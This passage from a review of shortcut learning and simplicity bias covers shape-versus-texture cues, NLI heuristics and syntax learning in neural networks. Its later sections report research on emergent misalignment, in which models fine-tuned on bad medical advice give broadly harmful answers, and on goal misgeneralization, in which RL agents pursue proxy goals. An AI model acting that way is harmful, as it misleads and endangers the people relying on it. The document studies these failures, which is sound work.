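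Shah and colleagues found the opposite. When they made their linear coordinate useless in 10% of examples, their networks never learned a slab. The difference probably lies in the data, because a network that sees the same examples repeatedly can memorise the exceptions, which removes the errors that would otherwise push it towards the harder cue. Qiu and colleagues report that slower learning of the harder cue was associated with worse results on datasets of limited size. Training for more steps is therefore not equivalent to adding examples, because only new examples keep producing errors that the network cannot memorise.

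*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies a shortcut and a perfect cue that are both linear. It attributes reliance on the shortcut to the classifier that training eventually approaches, because gradient training tends to maximise margins. A classifier can have a large margin while still using the shortcut if the input has enough other coordinates for it to memorise the exceptions. Longer training would then reinforce the shortcut, whereas in the worked example, which has no such coordinates, it removes reliance on the loud cue.

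#### Order is not always clear

The first claim has exceptions too. Qiu and colleagues found that a network learned a four-bit parity well before a ten-bit one, but learned parts of two staircase functions at the same time. Some methods for removing a proxy depend on a clear order. They stop training early, assume the network has learned only the proxy, and treat its mistakes as the disambiguating examples. On the staircase data, the examples these methods selected overlapped poorly with the real disambiguating examples, and accuracy on the worst group did not improve.

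### Speed as a rival to complexity, or its mechanism

If complex cues lose because networks learn them slowly, then complexity acts through learning speed, but speed is a rival explanation if a fast cue can beat a simpler one. Some researchers make these explanations hard to separate by defining complexity in terms of speed. Qiu and colleagues do this explicitly, measuring complexity by the time gradient training needs. It then follows from the definition that networks learn the simpler cue first. The definition doesn't settle whether learning times measured separately for each cue predict which one wins when both are present.

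Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, link the two less directly. Their measure, the leap, is roughly the largest number of new input bits that a network must discover at once. Parity of four bits has a leap of 4, because no smaller set of those bits says anything about the label. A staircase has a leap of 1, because each bit helps to find the next. For inputs of *n* bits, they conjecture that training time grows roughly as

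$$n^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$$

and they prove a version of this for certain functions and two-layer networks. The leap depends only on the function, so here complexity would act through speed.

Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), reaches a similar view. Ren splits the effect of one training step into several factors, including the gap between the network's prediction and the label, and finds that simpler, more compressible mappings are learned faster. In fine-tuning experiments, when Ren trained only the new output layer of a pre-trained network before training the whole network, less error remained for the second stage and the network's internal features changed less. This is consistent with the mechanism of gradient starvation, though the experiments had no competing cues.

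Changing how fast a network learns a cue is a better test than correlating learning speed with complexity. Changing a cue's amplitude or frequency does this without altering the rule. Hermann and colleagues' amplified cue could win even when it was less predictive, and in Tachet des Combes and colleagues' theorem the common cue starves an equally simple rare one of gradient. Speed therefore has effects that a measure of the rule alone cannot explain. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) instead made the boundary for the reliable cue more complex, which led networks of a fixed size to rely more on the proxy. Larger networks relied on it less. But a more complex boundary is presumably also slower to learn, so either complexity or learning speed could explain the result.

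The harder test is to make a network learn a complex cue quickly enough to adopt it over a simple one. Shah and colleagues came close by pairing 5-slabs with 7-slabs whose gaps were three times as wide. The network still adopted the simpler cue, but they did not report how long each cue took to learn alone, so the wider gaps may not have made the 7-slabs faster to learn. On Tsoy and Konstantinov's measure of early growth, stretching a 5-slab coordinate more than sixfold should make a unit pointing along it grow faster than one pointing along the linear coordinate, but none of these papers includes that experiment.

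A competition between the parity of four bits and a seven-bit staircase would avoid changing the scale of the input. The staircase is the majority vote of the running parities of its seven bits. Both cues have an average sensitivity of exactly 4, but the staircase has degree 7 and the parity has degree 4. Specifying the staircase also takes more information, because its seven bits must be named in order. Degree and program length therefore favour the parity, and sensitivity favours neither. But under the leap conjecture, the training time for 30-bit strings is about 30² for the staircase and 30⁴ for the parity, up to constants and logarithms, so speed strongly favours the staircase. If networks trained on both cues adopted the staircase, that would be evidence against degree and program length as predictors. It would not show whether speed or decodability was responsible, because the staircase's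 first bit alone gives the right answer 66% of the time and a linear probe could use it from the start.

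## Shape, texture and colour in image classifiers

Experimenters built most of the cues described so far, so they could choose how complex, prominent and predictive each one was. They have much less control over the best-known competition, between an object's shape and its texture, in networks trained on ordinary photographs. Both cues are predictive there, but nobody knows exactly how predictive.

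### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. Four standard networks classified all of these correctly. Style transfer then combined objects with textures to make 1,280 images. The score is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

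$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Shape bias excludes answers that name a third category. People who saw each image for 0.3 seconds, with no instruction about which cue to use, had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet had a shape bias of 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

One reason may be that ImageNet, the usual training set, hardly requires global shape. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels ranked the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. The patch network's top-five accuracy on the repainted pictures was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture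 can learn to rely on shape. But because texture was uninformative in the repainted pictures, that result does not show which cue the network would adopt if both were equally predictive.

### Cropping, blur and noise

Much milder changes to the photographs can also reverse the preference. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, started with random cropping, a standard form of data augmentation (altering training images to get more variety from them). Each crop may cover as little as 8% of the picture, so it can contain plenty of fur and no outline. When they always used the centre of the picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then went back to random crops and added other changes one by one:

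| Training of ResNet-50, each row adding to the one above | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
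| Changes applied to more of the images | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise merely because a network has become worse at using texture. Here, the fall in texture answers alone would have raised it to 33%, and the rise in shape answers alone would have raised it to 44%, so both contributed. ImageNet accuracy fell by more than five points, which suggests that texture was useful for the original task.

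The training objective mattered less. ResNet-50 had a higher shape bias when trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated than when trained on labels (32.3% against 21.9%). SimCLR, which trains a network to match differently altered copies of the same picture, produced a shape bias of 37.0%. But ordinary training on labels with the same alterations produced 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's advantage.

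Architecture also made some difference, but no architecture produced a majority of shape answers under standard training. Replacing convolution with attention left the score nearly unchanged, at 20.2% against 23.2%. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored from 14.9% to 36.7%.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the conflict images. The transferred "texture" often carries colour and pieces of outline with it. It covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

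Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

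| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Swin transformer | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

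The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle. The shuffle leaves the surface pattern intact inside pieces about 37 pixels wide, so a network that classified by texture alone should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance.

That conclusion depends on comparing treatments of unequal strength. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape. The shuffle also adds false edges between the pieces. They acknowledge that suppression is incomplete and can introduce artefacts. Because so much texture survives smoothing, the small drop in performance it causes is weak evidence that texture matters little.

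The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when each picture was cut into nine pieces and shuffled, which fits the claim that it makes little use of global shape. Much of the dispute is about what to call the local detail it does use. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, although it contains local shapes.

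### How one network can get opposite scores

Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each category and outputs the category with the highest total. A photograph of a cat gives "cat" 3 points from shape and 2 from texture, while an unrelated category always gets 2.5 points from other details.

| Picture | Points from shape | Points from texture | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | cat 3 | cat 2 | cat |
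| Texture removed | cat 3 | none | cat |
| Shape removed | none | cat 2 | the unrelated category |
| Cat shape with elephant texture everywhere | cat 3 | elephant 4 | elephant |

The network performs just as well without texture but fails completely without shape, so the suppression test indicates reliance on shape. On the conflict image, however, the same network has a shape bias of zero, because texture counts double when it also fills the background.

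The scores can differ even without this boost. If texture contributed 3.5 points in every picture, either cue alone would beat the unrelated category, so removing one would not reduce accuracy, but the network would still follow texture in every conflict. Suppression measures whether accuracy depends on a cue when the others remain, while a conflict test measures which cue the network follows when they indicate different categories. The conflict test is more relevant to proxies, provided that both cues appear at roughly their usual strength.

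The standard conflict images often fail to meet that condition. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to name the category of each cue. Agreement was much higher for shapes (0.73) than for textures (0.29), where 1 is perfect agreement. People may therefore have favoured shape partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

Kim and colleagues also point out that a network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. Shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. Across a range of convolutional networks, accuracy on the conflict images averaged 4% for shape and 21% for texture when the networks could use all their labels, and 20% and 30% when they had to choose among the preselected categories. These averages give a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40%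 in the second. Kim and colleagues' replacement benchmark uses separate shape and texture images and scores each cue by how highly the right category ranks among all the labels.

### Models that also read text

Models that combine images with language show a weaker texture preference. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a wide range of such models on the conflict images, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. When the models had to choose a category from a list, shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. CLIP, the image encoder inside many of them, scored about 60% on its own.

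For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, changing only the wording of the question moved shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy. The model must therefore have had access to both cues. In the original experiment, asking people to ignore shape also reduced their shape bias, from 96% to roughly 70%.

Colour ranked first in every comparison on synthetic shapes, but it can also lose in these models. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used the Stroop test from psychology, in which the word "red" might appear in blue ink. When word and ink disagreed, CLIP matched the picture to the right word 97.8% of the time but to the right ink colour only about 20% of the time. When scrambled letters replaced the word, about 78% of its answers matched the ink, so CLIP could detect the colour, but a meaningful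 word usually overrode it.

Teker and colleagues found that CLIP represented word identity more strongly and separably than ink colour. Shifting the representation along word directions also changed the model's preference more reliably than shifting it along colour directions. This fits an account based on decodability, but they measured the representations only after training.

### People who ignored the better cue

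In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) gave people and networks the same new categories to learn and controlled how predictive each cue was. Each picture showed a figure made of coloured patches, and its category depended on the figure's overall shape and one other feature: the position of a single coloured patch, the colour of one segment, the average patch size, or the colour of the whole figure. Some test pictures put the two cues in conflict, and others contained only one of them. Each experiment had 25 people. With five categories, chance accuracy was 20%.

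When both cues were always present in training, people followed shape and scored at chance on pictures that had only the other cue, which was patch position, segment colour or patch size. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the non-shape cue in every experiment. The researchers then removed the coherent shape from 20% of the training pictures, which made the other cue more predictive. The network now relied on that cue almost exclusively, while people ignored it and still followed shape.

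The colour of the whole figure was an exception. When the cues were equally predictive, 12 people relied on shape and 13 on colour. When shape was missing from some pictures, only 7 relied on shape. Each person mostly used one cue, although the group average looked like a mixture of the two.

Some of the human results reflect ability rather than preference. When Malhotra and colleagues removed shape, people reached 98.7% with the colour of the whole figure and 52.4% with patch size, but stayed at chance with segment colour and patch position. Telling them which feature to look for, with more time and a larger bonus, did not help. The network learned all four cues. Therefore, only the experiments with whole-figure colour and patch size test preference between cues people can learn, and people still chose shape over patch size.

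Prior training does not easily explain the difference. A ResNet-50 first trained on the repainted ImageNet pictures had a larger shape bias, but it switched to the non-shape cue once that cue was more predictive, even with all but its last layer frozen. But people had a lifetime of experience in which shape was useful, and no network has had anything comparable.

### Complexity measured on the same pictures

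Of the measures compared earlier, these papers apply only decodability to shape and texture in the same images, and the results are mixed. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith used the conflict images to fit linear probes to networks trained on ImageNet. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to decode than texture (77.9% against 65.6%), yet AlexNet's classifications favoured texture. In ResNet-50, texture was easier to decode (80.9% against 66.2%), in line with its classifications. These probes were fitted after training. Hermann and Lampinen probed networks before training, but only on synthetic objects, where shape was easier to decode than texture.

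Learning speed doesn't predict the texture preference well either. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained networks from scratch to classify ambiguous images by shape or by texture. On images of large letters made of small ones, where both tasks allow perfect accuracy, AlexNet learned to identify the large letter faster and from less data than the small ones. Yet the same architecture trained on ImageNet had a shape bias of only 28.2%, meaning that it usually favoured texture. The letter result counts against a general rule that networks learn texture faster, but small letters are an unusual texture, so it is weak evidence about natural textures such as fur.

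Learning speed is a better predictor in a similar but artificial competition. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) made small black-and-white images in which the class determined both where scattered pixels tended to fall and which combination of plus signs and crosses appeared. They defined a cue's complexity as the training time needed to learn it. On its own, the pixel pattern took about 95 passes through the data and the symbols about 849. A network trained on both scored 96.2% on images with only the pattern and 33.3%, which is chance, on images with only the symbols. When the pattern was wrong in 23% of the training images, the network also learned the symbols, scoring 85.0% on them alone. The separately measured learning times predicted which cue the network would adopt, but the experiment tested only one pair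 of cues, and the pattern is probably also closer to linear and easier to decode.

None of these papers estimates a description length or an average sensitivity for shape and texture. As with film reviews, the ranking by sensitivity would depend on how the image is edited. Texture would be less sensitive than shape to replacing one small patch, because its evidence is spread over the whole picture, but more sensitive to blurring.

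The augmentation results show that a measure of the cue alone cannot always predict which cue a network adopts. The same ResNet-50 architecture went from mostly texture answers to mostly shape answers when the training pictures changed. But an elephant's texture and a cat's outline each have the same program length, and the same sensitivity over a fixed set of pictures, whichever photographs a network trained on. A measure that ranks the two cues the same way for both networks must therefore be wrong about one of them.

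Because augmentation also changes how predictive each cue is, this result doesn't refute a simplicity bias between equally predictive cues. Blur and noise make texture less reliable, and larger crops keep more of the outline. Predictivity also matters for colour, which is simple by nearly every measure but a poor predictor of most ImageNet categories, and ResNet-50 loses less than 8% of its accuracy without it. Marty and colleagues' two-part code can accommodate both cases, because labels take more bits to encode with an unreliable cue, even if the cue itself has a short description. Testing that explanation on photographs would require training networks on pictures with only texture or only shape intact, estimating both parts of the code length under each form of augmentation, and predicting where the preference reverses.

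## Competing rules in language models

Researchers can sometimes count how often a cue in text gives the right label, which they cannot do for texture alone in photographs. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (guarantees that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on this task mostly check whether the hypothesis repeats parts of the premise.

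### Three heuristics for entailment

They describe three versions of this shortcut, each a special case of the one above it:

| Heuristic | The premise supposedly entails | Premise | Wrongly accepted hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
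| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

In MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, the lexical overlap heuristic is right for 2,158 of the pairs it applies to and wrong for 261, an accuracy of 89%. The other two heuristics are about 95% accurate. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut.

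The researchers then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs in which the relevant heuristic is right for half the pairs. They trained four models on MNLI. The last three columns of the table give accuracy on the pairs where a heuristic is wrong. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, heuristic right | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
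| DA, which ignores word order | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM, an LSTM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN, which receives a parse tree | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT scored 0% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object. The same pre-trained model does well at matching verbs to their subjects, so it probably represents the distinction between subject and object but doesn't rely on it for these pairs. McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the training set, and adding HANS-like examples to that set largely eliminated it. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, but they did equally well whether the heuristics were right or wrong, so the heuristics probably did not cause their errors.

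Testing word overlap against sentence structure, like testing colour against shape, does not distinguish between the complexity measures, because word overlap is probably simpler on all of them. Checking for repeated words takes a shorter program than parsing a sentence, does not depend on word order, and is probably easier to decode and faster to learn.

### Larger models on the same test

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested larger models by prompting them instead of training them on MNLI:

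| Model and prompt | HANS, heuristic right | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 96–97% | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro, no examples | 78–89% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, no examples | 59–70% | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B, three examples | 100% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| The same, reasoning step by step | 68–79% | 66.2% | 54.0% | 38.4% |

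A model can also score near zero because it always answers "entailment". Every pair in HANS has overlapping words, so such a model gets the same score as one that uses the heuristic. ChatGLM3-6B, given three examples, scored 100% on one half of HANS and 0% on the other. It also scored only 35.6% on ordinary pairs with three possible labels, so it was probably giving nearly the same answer to everything. Llama 2 70B scored 57.8% on the ordinary pairs, which rules out a constant answer.

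In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models and found that a few examples in the prompt greatly improved performance. This appears to conflict with the Llama 2 result, but the two studies took their examples from different sources. Yuan and colleagues used MNLI, where the heuristics usually work, while Madaan and colleagues used each benchmark's own data, which for HANS would include pairs that break the heuristics. Madaan and colleagues also found almost no sign that HANS had leaked into the training data.

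Newer models can still fail. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, which is close to chance. The fine-tuned baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS examples. Developers rarely report results on such benchmarks for large models, and none of these scores comes from a frontier model of 2026.

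### Less reliance on overlap, more information about it

Several methods that add no training examples try to stop a model from relying on overlap. They typically train a weak model that learns little beyond the shortcut, then use its predictions to reduce the weight of examples that the shortcut labels correctly. In one method, an example's weight is (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability the weak model gives to the right label. With γ = 2 and *p* = 0.9, the example has a hundredth of its normal weight.

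*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* measures what this does to the model's representations. A linear probe has to tell whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The score is compression, the number of bits needed to send the answers without a probe divided by the length of the prequential code, so a higher score means that the cue is easier to extract. These are the results for BERT on MNLI:

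| Model | Compression of the overlap cue | Accuracy where lexical overlap is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pre-trained | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuning with the debiasing method that gave the highest compression | 4.9 | 74.0% |

All eight debiased models relied less on overlap than the ordinary one, and overlap was easier to extract from them. Raising γ from 1 to 4 made it easier still. This may be because debiasing gives more weight to pairs where the words overlap but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. To treat these pairs as exceptions, the model may have to detect overlap more precisely.

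The two effects do not always occur together. On SNLI, a similar dataset, two of the seven debiased models did better on HANS even though overlap was slightly harder to extract from them. Still, the MNLI results are another case in which a probe fitted after training would be a misleading measure of how much a model relies on a feature.

### Word order or sentence structure

English questions allow a better-controlled comparison, because researchers can generate training sets that two rules fit perfectly. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while a hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary. Both rules turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" The rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule moves "doesn't" and produces an ungrammatical question.

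In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks on this task and on changing past-tense sentences to the present. In the second task, a verb could agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. LSTMs and GRUs, two similar types of recurrent network, had different preferences. Only networks built around a sentence's tree structure consistently favoured the hierarchical rule on both tasks.

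Transformers first seemed to favour the linear rule too. Murty and colleagues later found that transformers could switch to the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had fitted the training set, although deeper ones often failed to do so. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that the training objective explains much of the disagreement. The earlier experiments scored a network only on the question it produced, whereas Murty and colleagues trained language models, which must predict every word, including those in the original statement. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, and only language modelling consistently led to hierarchical generalisation. Its average accuracy on the conflict test was still only about 75% for English questions and for the tense task, though some runs reached 100%.

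In the question task, language modelling also gives the network more evidence about sentence structure. In half of the training pairs, the network only has to copy a statement, and some of these statements have a clause between the subject and the main verb. To predict "does" or "do" after such a clause, a language model has to identify which noun is the subject. The training set is therefore ambiguous about how to form questions but not about structure in general. This extra evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because transformers also learned the hierarchical rule in a simpler agreement task without such sentences.

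#### Both rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues then looked for each rule inside a single network by switching off some of its attention heads (the units that combine information from different words) without changing any weights. At training step 15,000, the full network was right on 30% of the conflict test. One subset of its heads, the hierarchical subnetwork, scored 100%, while another, the linear subnetwork, scored 0% but still fitted the original task. The linear subnetwork appeared at about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one at about step 9,000, and both remained until the end of training.

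The researchers found the hierarchical subnetwork by using 100 conflict examples to choose heads, so the selection supplied some information about the rule. But the same procedure failed on networks with random weights, so selection alone cannot explain the result.

This delayed switch away from the linear rule counts against the strong claim that a network never learns a second rule once the first fits every example. Qiu and colleagues' formula implies that the linear rule should leave no gradient for a competing rule on the question pairs. The pressure to switch may come from the other words a language model has to predict, but Ahuja and colleagues say the reason for the delay is still unclear.

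Training data also affects which rule a network learns. Adding 10,000 disambiguating examples to the original 100,000 led the network to learn the hierarchical rule within a few thousand steps, and a linear subnetwork could no longer be found. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) cites work by Mueller and Linzen in which models generalised hierarchically more readily after starting with simple, child-directed speech.

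### Comparing grammars by posterior probability

The linear rule for questions looks simpler, so a simplicity bias seems to predict the wrong result. Ahuja and colleagues reply that a language model has to account for whole sentences, and that a hierarchical grammar may be the simpler description of those. To test this, they used the agreement task, in which the final verb agrees either with its subject or with the nearest noun. For each grammar *G* and dataset *D*, they computed

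$$p(G\mid D)\propto p(G)\,p(D\mid G)$$

The prior *p*(*G*) comes from treating a grammar as a series of random choices about how many phrase symbols it has, how many rules each symbol has, and what each rule contains. Each extra symbol halves one factor of the prior, which adds one bit to the grammar's description, and specifying the symbol's rules takes more bits. The likelihood *p*(*D* | *G*) is the probability that the grammar generates the data. Taking −log₂ of the prior and the likelihood gives the lengths of the two parts of a code like that of Marty and colleagues, so the grammar with the highest posterior has the shortest total code.

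A linear grammar builds a sentence from left to right, one word at a time. It must repeat many of its rules for each position where a phrase can occur, whereas a hierarchical grammar can reuse them. A sentence type is a sequence of categories, such as determiner, singular noun, verb. The linear grammar needs 63 rules to generate 180 sentence types, and the hierarchical one needs 38. The training set contains only the 120 types that both grammars generate. A smaller version of the experiment has 12 shared types.

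The researchers also scored a "flat" grammar that lists the sentence types and a "one-state" grammar in which any category can follow any other. The table gives their results, converted to bits and rounded.

| Grammar | Grammar, 120 types | Data, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Grammar, 12 types | Data, 12 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 529 | 922 | **1,451** | 244 | 49 | 293 |
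| Linear | 893 | 889 | 1,782 | 274 | 43 | 317 |
| Flat | 6,589 | 828 | 7,417 | 405 | 43 | 449 |
| One-state | 84 | 3,314 | 3,398 | 74 | 175 | **248** |

They trained transformers on 50,000 sentences from each set. With 120 types, the networks chose the hierarchically correct main verb almost every time. With 12 types, they did so about half the time, which indicates no preference. The researchers consider both results consistent with the posteriors, because neither the hierarchical nor the linear grammar had the highest posterior on the 12-type set.

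The small set provides weaker support than that suggests. On that set, the hierarchical grammar is still favoured over the linear one by about 24 bits, so a learner choosing between the two should prefer it. A network using the one-state grammar would show no preference, but because that grammar ignores the subject, the network would also choose verbs badly on the training sentences. A network that had memorised the 12 types would also show no preference on new ones, but the flat grammar, which corresponds to memorisation, has the lowest posterior.

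A more serious problem is that the likelihood counts each sentence type once, although the network is trained on 50,000 sentences. On the large set, the linear grammar saves 33 bits each time the 120 types occur, which offsets its 364 extra bits after about 11 repetitions, or 1,300 sentences. At 50,000 sentences, the flat grammar would have the shortest code. Ahuja and colleagues count types to keep word frequencies out of the comparison, as earlier work on how children learn grammar does. They checked that the result holds under changes to the prior, but this doesn't address repetition. The posterior therefore predicts what transformers learn from the large set only if repeated sentence types add no evidence, and it is unclear why that should hold for a network trained on every sentence.

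### A broad disposition or a narrow one

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can be ambiguous in the same way. If every training example is bad medical advice, "give bad medical advice" and "give harmful answers" both fit the data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which the model adopts something like the second rule, a result that surveyed experts had not expected. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports harmful answers to 26.8% of prompts outside the training domain after fine-tuning on medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice.

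A small change to a model is enough to produce emergent misalignment. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) examines a 14-billion-parameter model changed only by adding rank-1 adapters to nine layers. An adapter is a small trainable addition to frozen weights, and a rank-1 adapter reads one direction in a layer and writes to another direction.

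*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update from the same group, investigates why models learn the broad disposition rather than the narrow one. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects favours the narrow disposition, since the broad one doesn't fit those examples, but the model still became broadly harmful with five good examples for each bad one. With 12 good examples for each bad one, the general harm disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

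To obtain a narrow model, the researchers penalized differences between its output probabilities and the original model's on questions outside medicine, measured by KL divergence. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no harmful answers to the general questions. The researchers then compared the narrow and broad solutions in two ways.

- **Efficiency** is how low the training loss gets for a given size of weight change. They rescaled each solution to a range of sizes, and the broad one reached a lower loss with a smaller change.
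- **Stability** is how slowly the loss rises under random changes to the weights. They replaced the trained weights *x* with

$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y$$

where *y* is random noise at right angles to *x*. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. When they removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow model also reverted to the broad disposition.

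Efficiency resembles the margin in Morwani and colleagues' theorem, which compares outputs while holding the overall size of the weights fixed. Stability resembles the basin size that Scimeca and colleagues measured. Both are related to a description length that depends on the learner, because small weight changes that tolerate noise take fewer bits to specify. The learner here is a pre-trained model, so a disposition can take few bits to specify because the model already represents something close to it.

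These measurements do not establish that efficiency and stability caused the model to adopt the broad solution. The researchers found the broad solution by minimising the training loss alone and the narrow one by minimising that loss plus a penalty. The broad solution should therefore have the lower training loss, and removing the penalty should move the narrow solution towards it. The comparison does show that the two solutions differ in how well they fit the data in practice.

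One of the update's authors suggests in the discussion below it that a narrow model sometimes fails to recognise a medical question and then incurs a large loss. Suppose the narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 on 95% of examples and 0.01 on the rest, while the broad model always gives it 0.8. The narrow model has a higher average probability, 0.86, but also a higher average loss, 0.48 bits per example against the broad model's 0.32. A commenter objects that language models are good at recognising medical questions, so such failures should be rare.

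Program length and sensitivity also predict the broad disposition, since the narrow one adds a condition and makes the model's behaviour change with the subject. An experimenter could separate program length from a complexity measure that depends on the pre-trained model by pairing a broad disposition that is short to state but unfamiliar to the model with a narrow one that the model already represents well.

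## Proxy goals in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward, so training can fail to distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour, as in the earlier coin example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) built video games with this ambiguity, trained agents on them, and then tested the agents in levels where the goals require different behaviour. They use "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in the new levels but pursues the wrong goal, which excludes agents that merely get stuck.

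### Coins, cheese and keys

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall | the coin can be anywhere | ran to the end and usually ignored the coin |
| Maze | the cheese is always in the upper right corner | the cheese can be anywhere | went to the corner |
| Maze | the goal is a yellow diagonal line | a yellow gem and a red diagonal line | chose the gem 89% of the time |
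| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

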